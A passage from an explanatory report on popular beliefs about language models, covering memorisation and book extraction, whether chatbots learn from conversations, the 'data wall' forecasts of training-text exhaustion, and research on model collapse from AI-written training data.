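The pretraining loss gives a rough estimate of the capacity needed to store the training text exactly. Dividing a loss in natural-log units by ln 2 gives the average number of bits needed to store each token, given the model's predictions. The K2-Horizon flagship finished pretraining at a loss of 0.98, or about 1.4 bits per token if that loss is in natural-log units. At that rate, exact storage would take about 700 times the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model. The real gap is probably wider, because a smaller model predicts text less well and so needs more bits per token.

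Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which can hold at most 16 bits of information. Even if every bit were devoted to the training text, the model would have less than 0.01 bits for each token. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on extending a measurement from tiny models to large ones.

Other measurements of capacity differ somewhat, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The lower figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), their models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times, whereas a database can store a fact after receiving it once. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that a model would need about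 a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise all of Wikidata, a public database of facts.

The shortage of space helps to explain why models learn general rules, such as the rules of arithmetic that Chiang imagined in a compressed file. Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text. The models did badly on text they hadn't seen while the collection was small enough to memorise, and began to improve once it exceeded their capacity. One theory is that a model with no space left for individual passages has to store what they have in common.

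### Some books are in there anyway

By the same arithmetic, a model has plenty of room to store particular texts. At 1.4 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs about 140,000 bits, which is the capacity of roughly 39,000 parameters. That is less than one in a million of the parameters in a 70-billion-parameter model.

Models do store some books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) examined models whose weights anyone can download, and showed that passages covering about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* could be extracted from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Larger models had also memorised much of *1984* and *The Alchemist*, but little of many other books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) obtained thousands of words of the same Harry Potter book, nearly verbatim, from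 each of the four commercial chatbots it tested.

The model produces a memorised passage in the same way as any other text, one token at a time. At each point in the passage, the book's next token is far more probable than any alternative. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, compare this to a loaded die that lands on 3 in 95% of throws. When the software always picks the most probable token, Llama 3.1 can reproduce the book almost exactly from its opening words, and it does so every time.

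The most likely reason that popular books are the ones affected is that the web contains many copies and quotations of them. Experiments on web text by Morris and colleagues fit this explanation. After the researchers carefully removed duplicates, models trained on a large enough collection completed passages from it no more often than passages outside it. The passages the models did complete were easy to predict.

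It is fair to say that a model stores such a book, but it doesn't contain a file of the book. On an ordinary computer, an engineer can point to the ones and zeros that make up a document. Lemley and Cooper explain that even the people who built a model generally can't do this, because researchers don't yet know how models store specific information.

Courts have also had trouble deciding whether a model contains copies of its training data. In 2025 a court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained a copy of certain song lyrics, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of Getty's photographs. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some of the American cases, and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy only where someone can extract the work easily. On that approach, whether a model contains a copy depends on the model and the work.

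### Learning from chats

Another common belief is that a chatbot learns from each conversation as it happens. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 Chinese users about ChatGPT's memory feature. Some thought the chatbot continuously absorbed their conversations into its training data. One of them worried that the company might be relabelling old chats and putting them into the model. Others believed that everything disappeared when they closed the window, and several said they had no idea. A software engineer came closest to the truth, describing a system that picks out points worth remembering and keeps them in a separate memory.

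That description fits the notes that some products store outside the model. Deleting a note removes it from future conversations but doesn't change the weights.

The worry about relabelled chats is wrong about timing but has some basis, since a company can train a later model on saved conversations. Anything that model learns from them is then in the weights that all its users share. One student in the Copilot study thought that other users' ratings of answers taught the system which answers were popular. This resembles RLHF, except that developers do RLHF in a separate training run. Although weights stay fixed during a chat, a company may still be allowed to train on the conversation later, depending on its terms at the time and often on the type of account and the settings.

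Companies haven't made it easy to find out what happens to users' data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, cite earlier criticism that OpenAI was not open about which user data it trained on or who reviewed it. They asked 21 people to use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to arrange a hotel booking, stopping just before the end, and to draw where they thought their data went. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used Expedia's. The participants had a simpler picture of the ChatGPT arrangement and trusted it more, even though it involved a second company.

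If a chat does become training data, the model will probably retain little of it, at least when it is a small part of a huge collection. Morris and colleagues tried to identify training passages by their unusually low loss. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, their test scored 96 with about 19 million training samples but only 55 with about 171 million, on a scale where 50 is about as good as guessing. They predict that the test would do no better than chance on the average passage in current models, which train on far more text for their size. This prediction may not apply to a secret that appears many times in the data, or to post-training, where developers often use much smaller collections than in pretraining.

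### Lin's taxonomy

Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* puts the belief in live learning and the belief that chatbots remember nothing under one heading, because both confuse the places where a system can keep information. The whole list is as follows:

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete or parrots | Pretraining teaches next-token prediction | A finished system has had more training and may use tools |
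| Models are the average of the internet | Pretraining teaches a distribution over possible continuations | Individual outputs depend on the prompt and settings |
| Models just memorise their training data | They can reproduce some passages | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | Weights stay fixed, and products may store notes | Weights, context and outside storage are separate |
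| Fine-tuning and RLHF are a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | Both change the same weights that hold knowledge and skills |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence at a task is different from agency |

Most of these claims contain something true, so Lin needs a way to tell when a partly true claim gives a false account. A claim is a misconception if it ignores one of four distinctions and also leads people to a mistaken conclusion about the system they are discussing. The distinctions are between pretraining and the deployed system, between a model's learned distribution and a particular output, among the three places where a system keeps information, and between competence and agency.

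"The model predicts the next token" passes the test as a description of how a model produces text, but fails when someone concludes from it that the model can't give reliable answers about genes, for example. Lin cites GeneGPT, which let a language model query a US government centre's online biotechnology databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Lin also applies the test to publishers' rules on AI. The academic publisher SAGE warns authors that some models have training data only up to a certain year, so their knowledge may be incomplete. The warning is true of the weights, but it may mislead an author whose chatbot searches the web.

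The test does not always match the Searchlight survey's answer key. A person who chose word prediction but concludes that a model can only repeat the web has a misconception in Lin's sense. A person who chose the database because Copilot searches the web may not have one, if they know the summary can be wrong.

Lin's scheme offers concepts and examples but doesn't measure how common each belief is or whether learning the distinctions corrects it. Its outline of training goes from pretraining to instruction tuning and RLHF, with no separate stage for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the scheme is more useful for beliefs about memory and finished products than for beliefs about what further training can achieve.

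### Where the beliefs come from

The best evidence on why people hold these beliefs concerns how the models are presented. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The companion video changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models. Because the assignment was random, the videos must have caused the difference. But the study measured beliefs about the models' minds, not their training, so it shows only that a brief message can change beliefs of this general kind.

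The evidence on chat interfaces is weaker but more directly relevant. Before Copilot answered, it displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho". Seymour and colleagues think these messages encouraged participants to see it as a search engine, but they had no comparison group without the messages. Participants had picked up their ideas by trial and error, from friends and on social media, and none mentioned learning from guidance by Microsoft or any other company. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study the informal theories people form when they can't see how a chatbot works, including theories about where it gets its knowledge.

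Researchers have also studied how language contributes to these misconceptions, again mostly through interviews. CNTI found that people lacked a vocabulary for what chatbots do, so they talked about "thinking" and "reading". Sometimes this was only shorthand, but people also tended to assume that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to. The field's own terms make this worse. Lemley and Cooper complain that "training" and "memorization" have precise technical meanings as well as everyday ones. Neither process is much like a student preparing for an exam. Lin cites research showing that computer scientists increasingly describe their systems in human terms and that news coverage amplifies the habit.

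Secrecy probably matters too, especially for mistakes about the later stages of training, but this is conjecture. Leading companies have published much less about their methods since OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. A journalist can find out far more about GPT-3's training data than about Claude Opus 5's, so the older model is easier to write about, and readers may assume that newer ones work the same way. Secrecy can't be the main reason that 45% of Americans chose a database, because the basic facts about next-token prediction were public long before 2023.

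Corrections of public misconceptions can also mislead, because some were accurate when written but are now outdated, and others leave out part of what current products do. CNTI corrects its interviewees by saying that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms, not from reasoning. Developers have since trained models to work through problems in writing before they answer, and may already have been doing so when CNTI wrote this, so the correction now depends on a disputed definition of reasoning. Mishra wants everyone to know at least that AI "generates rather than retrieves", but Copilot does both. None of these studies measured how much old explanations contribute to what the public believes.

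The influence of sellers' and critics' interests is harder still to assess. In the copyright cases, people with something at stake choose how to describe the models. Anthropic's lawyers have described what a model learns as "statistical correlations", which makes copying sound unlikely. Artists suing Stability AI quoted its former chief executive, Emad Mostaque, who had boasted in 2022 that the company "squished" 100,000 gigabytes of images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That makes the model sound like an archive. But he put the number of images at 2 billion, which leaves only one or two bytes per image, so the file can't have kept them all. It is unknown whether statements like these, or advertising, have changed what the public believes.

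### Training a small model in class

Training a language model may help people understand chatbots in ways that using them does not. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) describes a browser tool that trains tiny language models with only a few million parameters. First-year computing students at a Finnish university used it before their course had covered machine learning. They picked a collection of text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and watched the model's output change from random characters to fairly coherent sentences within minutes.

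Before and after a homework assignment, 162 students explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The share who blamed the training data, for example because there was too little of it, rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated an English answer into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10.

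This is encouraging for such a short exercise, but Pope and Tedre describe no control group, and students who have just chosen training data are likely to mention it. The study also doesn't show how long the change lasted. The exercise taught students about a model trained only to continue text, so they would have learned why a chatbot isn't a database, but not how reinforcement learning changes a model afterwards.

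## 2022–2026: the claim that training data is running out

The "data wall" is the supposed point at which AI progress stops because developers have used up the text that people have written. Unlike the belief that chatbots look up their answers, this idea came from researchers and had a sound basis. In 2022 a team at DeepMind studied how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. They found that both should increase together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a similar amount of compute because it trained on four times as much text. A developer who followed the team's ratio and bought more chips would also need more text, and people were not writing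 it fast enough.

### Epoch AI's estimate

The best-known forecast is Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that, if trends continue, the largest training runs will use all of this text between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval), with a median year of 2028.

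They started from the size of Google's index, which they took as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines reach. It has about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes / 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain, so Villalobos and colleagues simulated that uncertainty and got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then made two adjustments. Research on filtering suggested that only 10 to 40% of web text was worth training on after duplicates were removed. Research on repetition suggested that training on the same text several times could be worth as much as having 3 to 5 times more text. Applying both adjustments to the median gives a range from about 150 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

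The 300 trillion is therefore an "effective" stock, in which each good token counts several times. The number of different tokens is roughly 50 to 200 trillion. The estimate already includes filtering and reuse of web data, so people who cite either in reply to Epoch are partly double-counting.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated demand for training text by averaging two projections. The first assumed that training sets would keep growing about 2.4-fold a year, from roughly 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The second started from a projection of compute and used the Chinchilla ratio to calculate the matching amount of text. They thought the stock of text was growing by at most 10% a year, so demand would catch up with it fairly soon even if their estimate of the stock was quite inaccurate.

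The forecast applies only if training sets keep growing, models follow the Chinchilla ratio, and only public text written by people is counted. The date moved to 2027 if developers trained smaller models on five times as many tokens per parameter, and to 2025 if they used a hundred times as many. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that using all the text "would not necessarily lead to a complete halt of progress". They expected developers to find ways around the shortage, because scarcity would give them a reason to spend more on looking.

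The paper's 2022 version was much more pessimistic. It estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. It treated high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Evidence that models can usefully train on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Within two years, the forecast date moved from 2024 to 2028, mainly because researchers had learned that the existing text was more useful than they had thought.

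### How the conditions got lost

The Associated Press reported the 2024 forecast on the day it came out. *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* (O'Brien, 2024) opens with a projection that companies "will exhaust the supply" between 2026 and 2032, and doesn't say that this depends on trends continuing. It later quotes a computer scientist who doubts that developers need ever larger models. Fortune (2024) ran its version with the subheading "A 2- to 8-year cliff".

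A feature in Nature that December gave only the midpoint of the interval, saying that AI was "likely to run out of training data in about four years' time". It then explained the two trends and quoted Villalobos as saying that he didn't think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking. Readers who saw only the headline, which said that the AI revolution was running out of data, would have missed the explanation and the quote.

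The old forecast continued to circulate alongside the new one. In August 2026 the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr) published *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* ("AI is eating up the internet, but we will soon have nothing left to feed it"). It gives the 2026–2032 range without conditions and adds that high-quality text may run out as early as 2026. The latter date appears to come from the 2022 version, whose forecast reporters usually give as 2026, although Villalobos and colleagues themselves give it as 2024. Elon Musk said that the data had already been "exhausted", according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*. OpenMined rejects the claim, but it has an interest in the matter because it promotes access to private data.

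Training on a text doesn't destroy it, so the next model can train on it too. The comparison with mining causes a separate misunderstanding by suggesting that text gets used up. O'Brien quotes Tamay Besiroglu, one of the Epoch researchers, comparing the search for text to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a natural resource. Epoch projected that a single training run would become large enough to use the whole stock of public text. Developers could still train models of that size afterwards, but they could no longer increase the amount of public text with each new one.

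### How much text one run needs

Consider a run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 570 times the compute for pretraining the K2-Horizon flagship. With 20 tokens per parameter, the usual formula for training compute becomes

compute = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

parameters = √(1.2 × 10²⁷ / 120) ≈ 3.16 trillion

tokens = 20 × 3.16 trillion ≈ 63 trillion

That is about a fifth of Epoch's estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the number of tokens grows only with the square root of compute, so a run would need about 22 times as much compute to use the full stock.

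Developers seldom keep to this ratio, however. It gives the best model for a given amount of training, but a smaller model is cheaper to run each time someone uses it. For a popular product, that saving can justify training a smaller model for longer. The table shows what happens if compute stays at 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
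| 20 | 3.16 trillion | 63 trillion | 21% |
| 100 | 1.41 trillion | 141 trillion | 47% |
| 200 | 1 trillion | 200 trillion | 67% |
| 2,000 | 0.32 trillion | 632 trillion | 211% |

Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at about ten times the Chinchilla ratio. The 32-billion-parameter model in the K2-Horizon family was trained on about 684 tokens per parameter, or 34 times the ratio. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that frontier models are trained at up to 100 times the ratio, which in this example would take twice as much text as Epoch estimates exists. How soon developers run short of text therefore depends heavily on how much they care about running costs.

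A developer that is short of text can also train a larger model on the text it has. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could match the effect of up to 100 times more compute at the Chinchilla ratio before the gains level off. The larger model would be expensive to run.

Known training sets are still below these amounts. In 2025 Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, and Alibaba about 36 trillion for Qwen3. *CypherTurn* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai pretrained GLM-5, released in February 2026, on 28.5 trillion, and gives 15.5 trillion for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. *OpenResearcher* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used 25 trillion for its small Nemotron-3-Nano. Continuing Epoch's historical trend from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would give about 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Meta's and Alibaba's sets were therefore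 above the trend in 2025, while GLM-5's was about half the trend figure for 2026. The closed laboratories with the strongest models don't publish their figures and may use much more. Token counts can also include images, repeats and text written by models, so they don't show how much human-written text was used.

### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, to find out what repetition costs. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that had seen 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula to the results:

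effective tokens = U + 15 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7U tokens of fresh text, nearly as much as if no text were repeated. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U.

The formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition because it does not allow for another pass making a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on just 200 million tokens and found that too many passes raised the loss on held-out text. The models were overfitting, which means they learned the particular passages at the expense of patterns that generalise. The researchers prevented much of this with stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. The best value for their largest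 models was about 30 times the usual one. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that without these changes, training would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well, even with unlimited compute. The result is promising, but frontier training sets are about 100,000 times larger than the one in this test. The researchers predict from their scaling laws that the advantage will last at larger sizes.

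Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with fresh text for models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. On a second pass a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after a number of passes that they approximate as

passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

This comes to about 5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at 300, so models trained for longer can be trained on more repeated data. Large models can use less repetition of a fixed collection. In a separate test on such a collection, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Going over one portion of the text repeatedly before moving to the next gave worse results than spreading the repeats out.

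These measurements fit the factor of 3 to 5 that Epoch used and suggest that ordinary repetition won't stretch the stock much further. Better training methods might, since *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that strong weight decay reduces the penalty for repetition by about 70%.

### Better text

Filtering increases the value of each token. Patel, a podcast host, and Han tried to measure how much progress in pretraining came from better text and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public text collection and a public training recipe, which includes the model's design and how its weights are adjusted. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, copies the Reddit-based method that OpenAI used for GPT-2. The newest, Ultra-FineWeb,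 uses software that predicts which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han trained models by combining recipes and collections from different years. They couldn't compare losses because the training texts differed, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

They attribute a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency to data and a 3.7-fold gain to changes in the models. With 2025 data, a model needed only a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44-fold.

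The newer collections are also far larger, but size probably contributed little to this result. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which at 20 tokens per parameter requires only 5.8 billion tokens, and even the 2019 collection had about 9 billion.

A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is about 200,000 times smaller than the K2-Horizon flagship's pretraining, so the ratio between the two gains may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for those models, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. They also think 3.7 understates the value of research on models, much of which made very large runs possible.

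Strict filtering also worsens the shortage of text, because a developer who keeps only the best tenth of the web has to repeat that text more often. Patel and Han point out that developers can improve a fixed collection only so far by selecting from it, and that progress in pretraining could stall if text written by models is a poor substitute. They did not test this and say they have no particular reason to expect it.

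### Private text, licensed text and other media

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and that messaging apps hold about the same number. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand more than doubles every year. Much of this text is low quality, and no company has all of it. Training on private messages would also seriously breach privacy.

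Licensing does more to give a company legal access to text than to increase the amount available. Interconnects' *We aren't running out of training data* puts Reddit's share of Dolma, an open collection that the Allen Institute built for its models, at 3.4%. Reddit's licensing contracts reportedly cost about $60 million a year, and Interconnects suspects that companies sign such deals largely to avoid lawsuits. It argues that small and open developers will run short of data, while Google and OpenAI can pay for it. As website owners restricted access, the share of tokens off limits to crawlers in the most heavily used, highest-quality web sources rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20 and 33% in 2024, Nature reports.

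Companies can pay people to write what is missing, as Pike noted, but not in bulk. Epoch calculated that 10 million people typing full time for a year would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Computer code is a cheaper supplement. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training text could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language.

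Pictures and video are plentiful, but Epoch doesn't think they would be enough to prevent a shortage. It estimates that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. The totals depend heavily on that conversion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took a more generous view of visual data in a talk described by Nature, calculating that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data by sight as a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens. Researchers still don't know how much training on video at that scale would improve a model's reasoning in text.

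### Training on tasks

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't draw on Epoch's stock, because the model writes the text it learns from. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture found an argument that was not on the web. But this kind of training still has to start from a capable pretrained model, and checkable tasks are easier to find in mathematics than in, say, management.

### Where data does hold progress back

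An early forum post, *The Data Wall is Important*, argued that developers' confidence about getting past the wall was poor evidence, because companies that need investors would sound confident either way. If the wall was real, it might be very hard to build models much stronger than GPT-4. The warning about incentives was fair, but models have since become far stronger than GPT-4, so a shortage of data did not stop progress at that level.

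The evidence is much better for a weaker claim, that data now limits how developers can use additional compute. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes pretraining as entering a period in which developers must use extra compute to repeat, paraphrase or distill the text they have. In December 2025 the MAD Podcast interviewed Sebastian Borgeaud, one of Google's pretraining leads for Gemini 3. The host's summary, in *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025), describes a shift from an era of "infinite data" to a "data-limited regime", in which choosing text and measuring its effects matter as much as the amount of text. According to the summary, Borgeaud thinks that scaling laws are changing but not dead.

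For some languages and subjects, the shortage is already severe. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Muennighoff and colleagues report that filtering one large web collection leaves around 100 million tokens of text for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls data the "true limiting factor" and lists high-quality code, mathematics and medicine among the fields with acute shortages.

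The most important gap in training data may be records of how experts work. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that models' abilities follow the data they have. Models became good at programming, and software development is unusually well documented because public repositories preserve successive versions of programs and the discussions about them. A scientific paper reports only the end of the research process. The choice of experiment, the failed attempts and the arguments with colleagues seldom reach the web, and models can't easily invent them, because checking a claim about the physical world often requires an experiment. The essay's claim that language models show "no notable signs of generalization" goes too far and is hard to reconcile with their recent discoveries in mathematics, but its point about missing records doesn't depend on that claim.

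Chatbots may also be reducing the supply of new public text. 爱范儿 reports that programmers asked more than 200,000 questions a month on the forum Stack Overflow before ChatGPT appeared, and fewer than 50,000 a month two years later. The most skilled and respected contributors were more likely than others to leave. Many of the missing questions presumably now go to chatbots. The companies that run the chatbots may still receive these exchanges, but the exchanges no longer become public text that any developer can use.

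Some companies now specialise in producing expert data. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes how the American firm Snorkel AI worked with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center to identify patients with HER2-positive cancer. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records, and the developers refined the labelling against 3,200 real records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model classified 93% of cases correctly. This was a narrow task, very different from training a frontier model, but it shows how specialists can, with a small amount of their time, help label many more records than they could read themselves.

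## 2023–2026: the claim that training on AI-written text ruins models

A developer who is short of human text can have a model write more. Many people believe that this text, which researchers call synthetic data, ruins any model trained on it. The belief goes back to a real finding. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that language models get worse when each one learns from the output of the one before, an effect they called model collapse. A first version appeared in 2023, and *Nature* published the paper in July 2024.

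### The experiment in Nature

The researchers took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity on held-out articles fell from 115 to 34. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each one, which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. The next generation trained on that collection and wrote another one, and so on up to generation 9.

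In the best-known version of the experiment, no generation of the model after the first trained on any of the original articles, and perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance declined only slightly.

The samples of text made more of an impression than the numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about Perpendicular Revival architecture, though not very accurately. The generation 5 model listed languages, and the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. To test whether repetition was causing the decline, the researchers penalised it, but the later models did even worse.

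The researchers generated text with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step and drops the rest. This probably contributed to the result, because it made unusual text less likely to reach the next generation. The decline also seems to have had a limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that perplexity in the 2023 version of the experiment rose, fell back and then levelled off at about 12.5 to 50% above the first model's.

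### How rare items disappear

Collapse can happen even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Take a collection of 100 captions, of which 90 are about dogs, 9 about cats and 1 about an axolotl. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new captions at random. The probability that none of them mentions an axolotl is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The same calculation for cats gives 0.91^100, or less than one in 10,000. If the axolotl is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model trained only on these captions can bring it back. If it appears twice, its share doubles, but it can still disappear later. By the tenth generation, the axolotl has disappeared in more than four out of five cases.

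Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare items early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They prove that in a simple case like this one, all the captions will eventually be about the same animal. Each animal's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so the axolotl has a 1% chance. Real models also introduce errors because they can't represent the data perfectly and training doesn't find the best possible weights.

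A larger collection slows the process. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected number of generations before only one item is left grows with the size of the collection multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed total collapse. But an item that appears only once has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the next generation, whether the collection has a hundred items or a trillion.

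### Keeping the original data

If the original 100 captions stay in the training set, the axolotl can't disappear from it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping the original data by pretraining models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each generation of models produced a new collection of the same size, which replaced the previous collection in one series and was added to all the earlier data in the other.

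When the researchers replaced the data, the loss on held-out stories rose with every generation. When they added to it, the loss stayed the same or fell. The models in the second series had more text to train on, so the researchers also tried all-synthetic collections that grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, but more slowly. Keeping the original stories therefore mattered, not just having more text. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so even the starting collection was synthetic.)

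The researchers also studied a much simpler system, a series of linear models in which each learns from data that the previous one labelled. There the difference can be worked out exactly. The table counts the first model's error as 1:

| Training data for generation i | Error that generation i adds | Total after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic batch | 1 | 100 |
| Only synthetic data, but i times as much | 1/i | 5.2 |
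| All real and synthetic data so far | 1/i² | 1.63 |

In the last row, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so its random errors move the model by 1/i, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several other studies in which keeping the original data also kept the error bounded. This does not always protect the model completely. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error of an image model still rose slowly.

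### The case for "strong" collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that mixing in real data doesn't solve the problem and that as little as 1% synthetic data can be enough to cause collapse. Their proof also concerns simple regression models rather than language models. When there is plenty of data, the error is approximately

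error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, σ² is the random noise in the data, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures the systematic error in the source of the synthetic data. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose σ² and c² are both 1, d is 100 and 1% of the data is synthetic. The second term is then 0.01², or 0.0001. With real data alone, the error would reach 0.0001 at a million examples and 0.000001 at 100 million. With 1% synthetic data, it can never fall below 0.0001. At a 10% share, that limit would be a hundred times higher. By collapse, Dohmatob and colleagues mean that more data eventually stops improving the model, not that the model breaks down. The limit can be very low if the synthetic data is scarce or accurate.

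They also trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on children's stories. Adding synthetic stories made the model improve more slowly as the amount of text grew. They predicted that it would eventually stop improving.

The two results are compatible because the papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a series of models has collapsed if the error keeps growing, and Dohmatob and colleagues say it has collapsed if the error stops falling. A series whose error levels off has collapsed by the second definition but not by the first. In the last row of the table, the hundredth model has a hundred times as much data as the first and slightly more error. The same amount of real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of the first model's.

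The assumptions differ too. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the original data is kept and that new errors are random. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic source has a fixed bias, that its share stays constant as the collection grows, and that nobody removes the bad examples. Schaeffer, who worked on both *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and *Position*, found with his colleagues that 28 papers on the subject used eight definitions of collapse. They think the most alarming results depend on unrealistic conditions, above all deleting all real data after each generation.

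Neither analysis covers what developers mostly do, which is to generate text with information from outside the model.

### Rewriting, problem-writing and distillation

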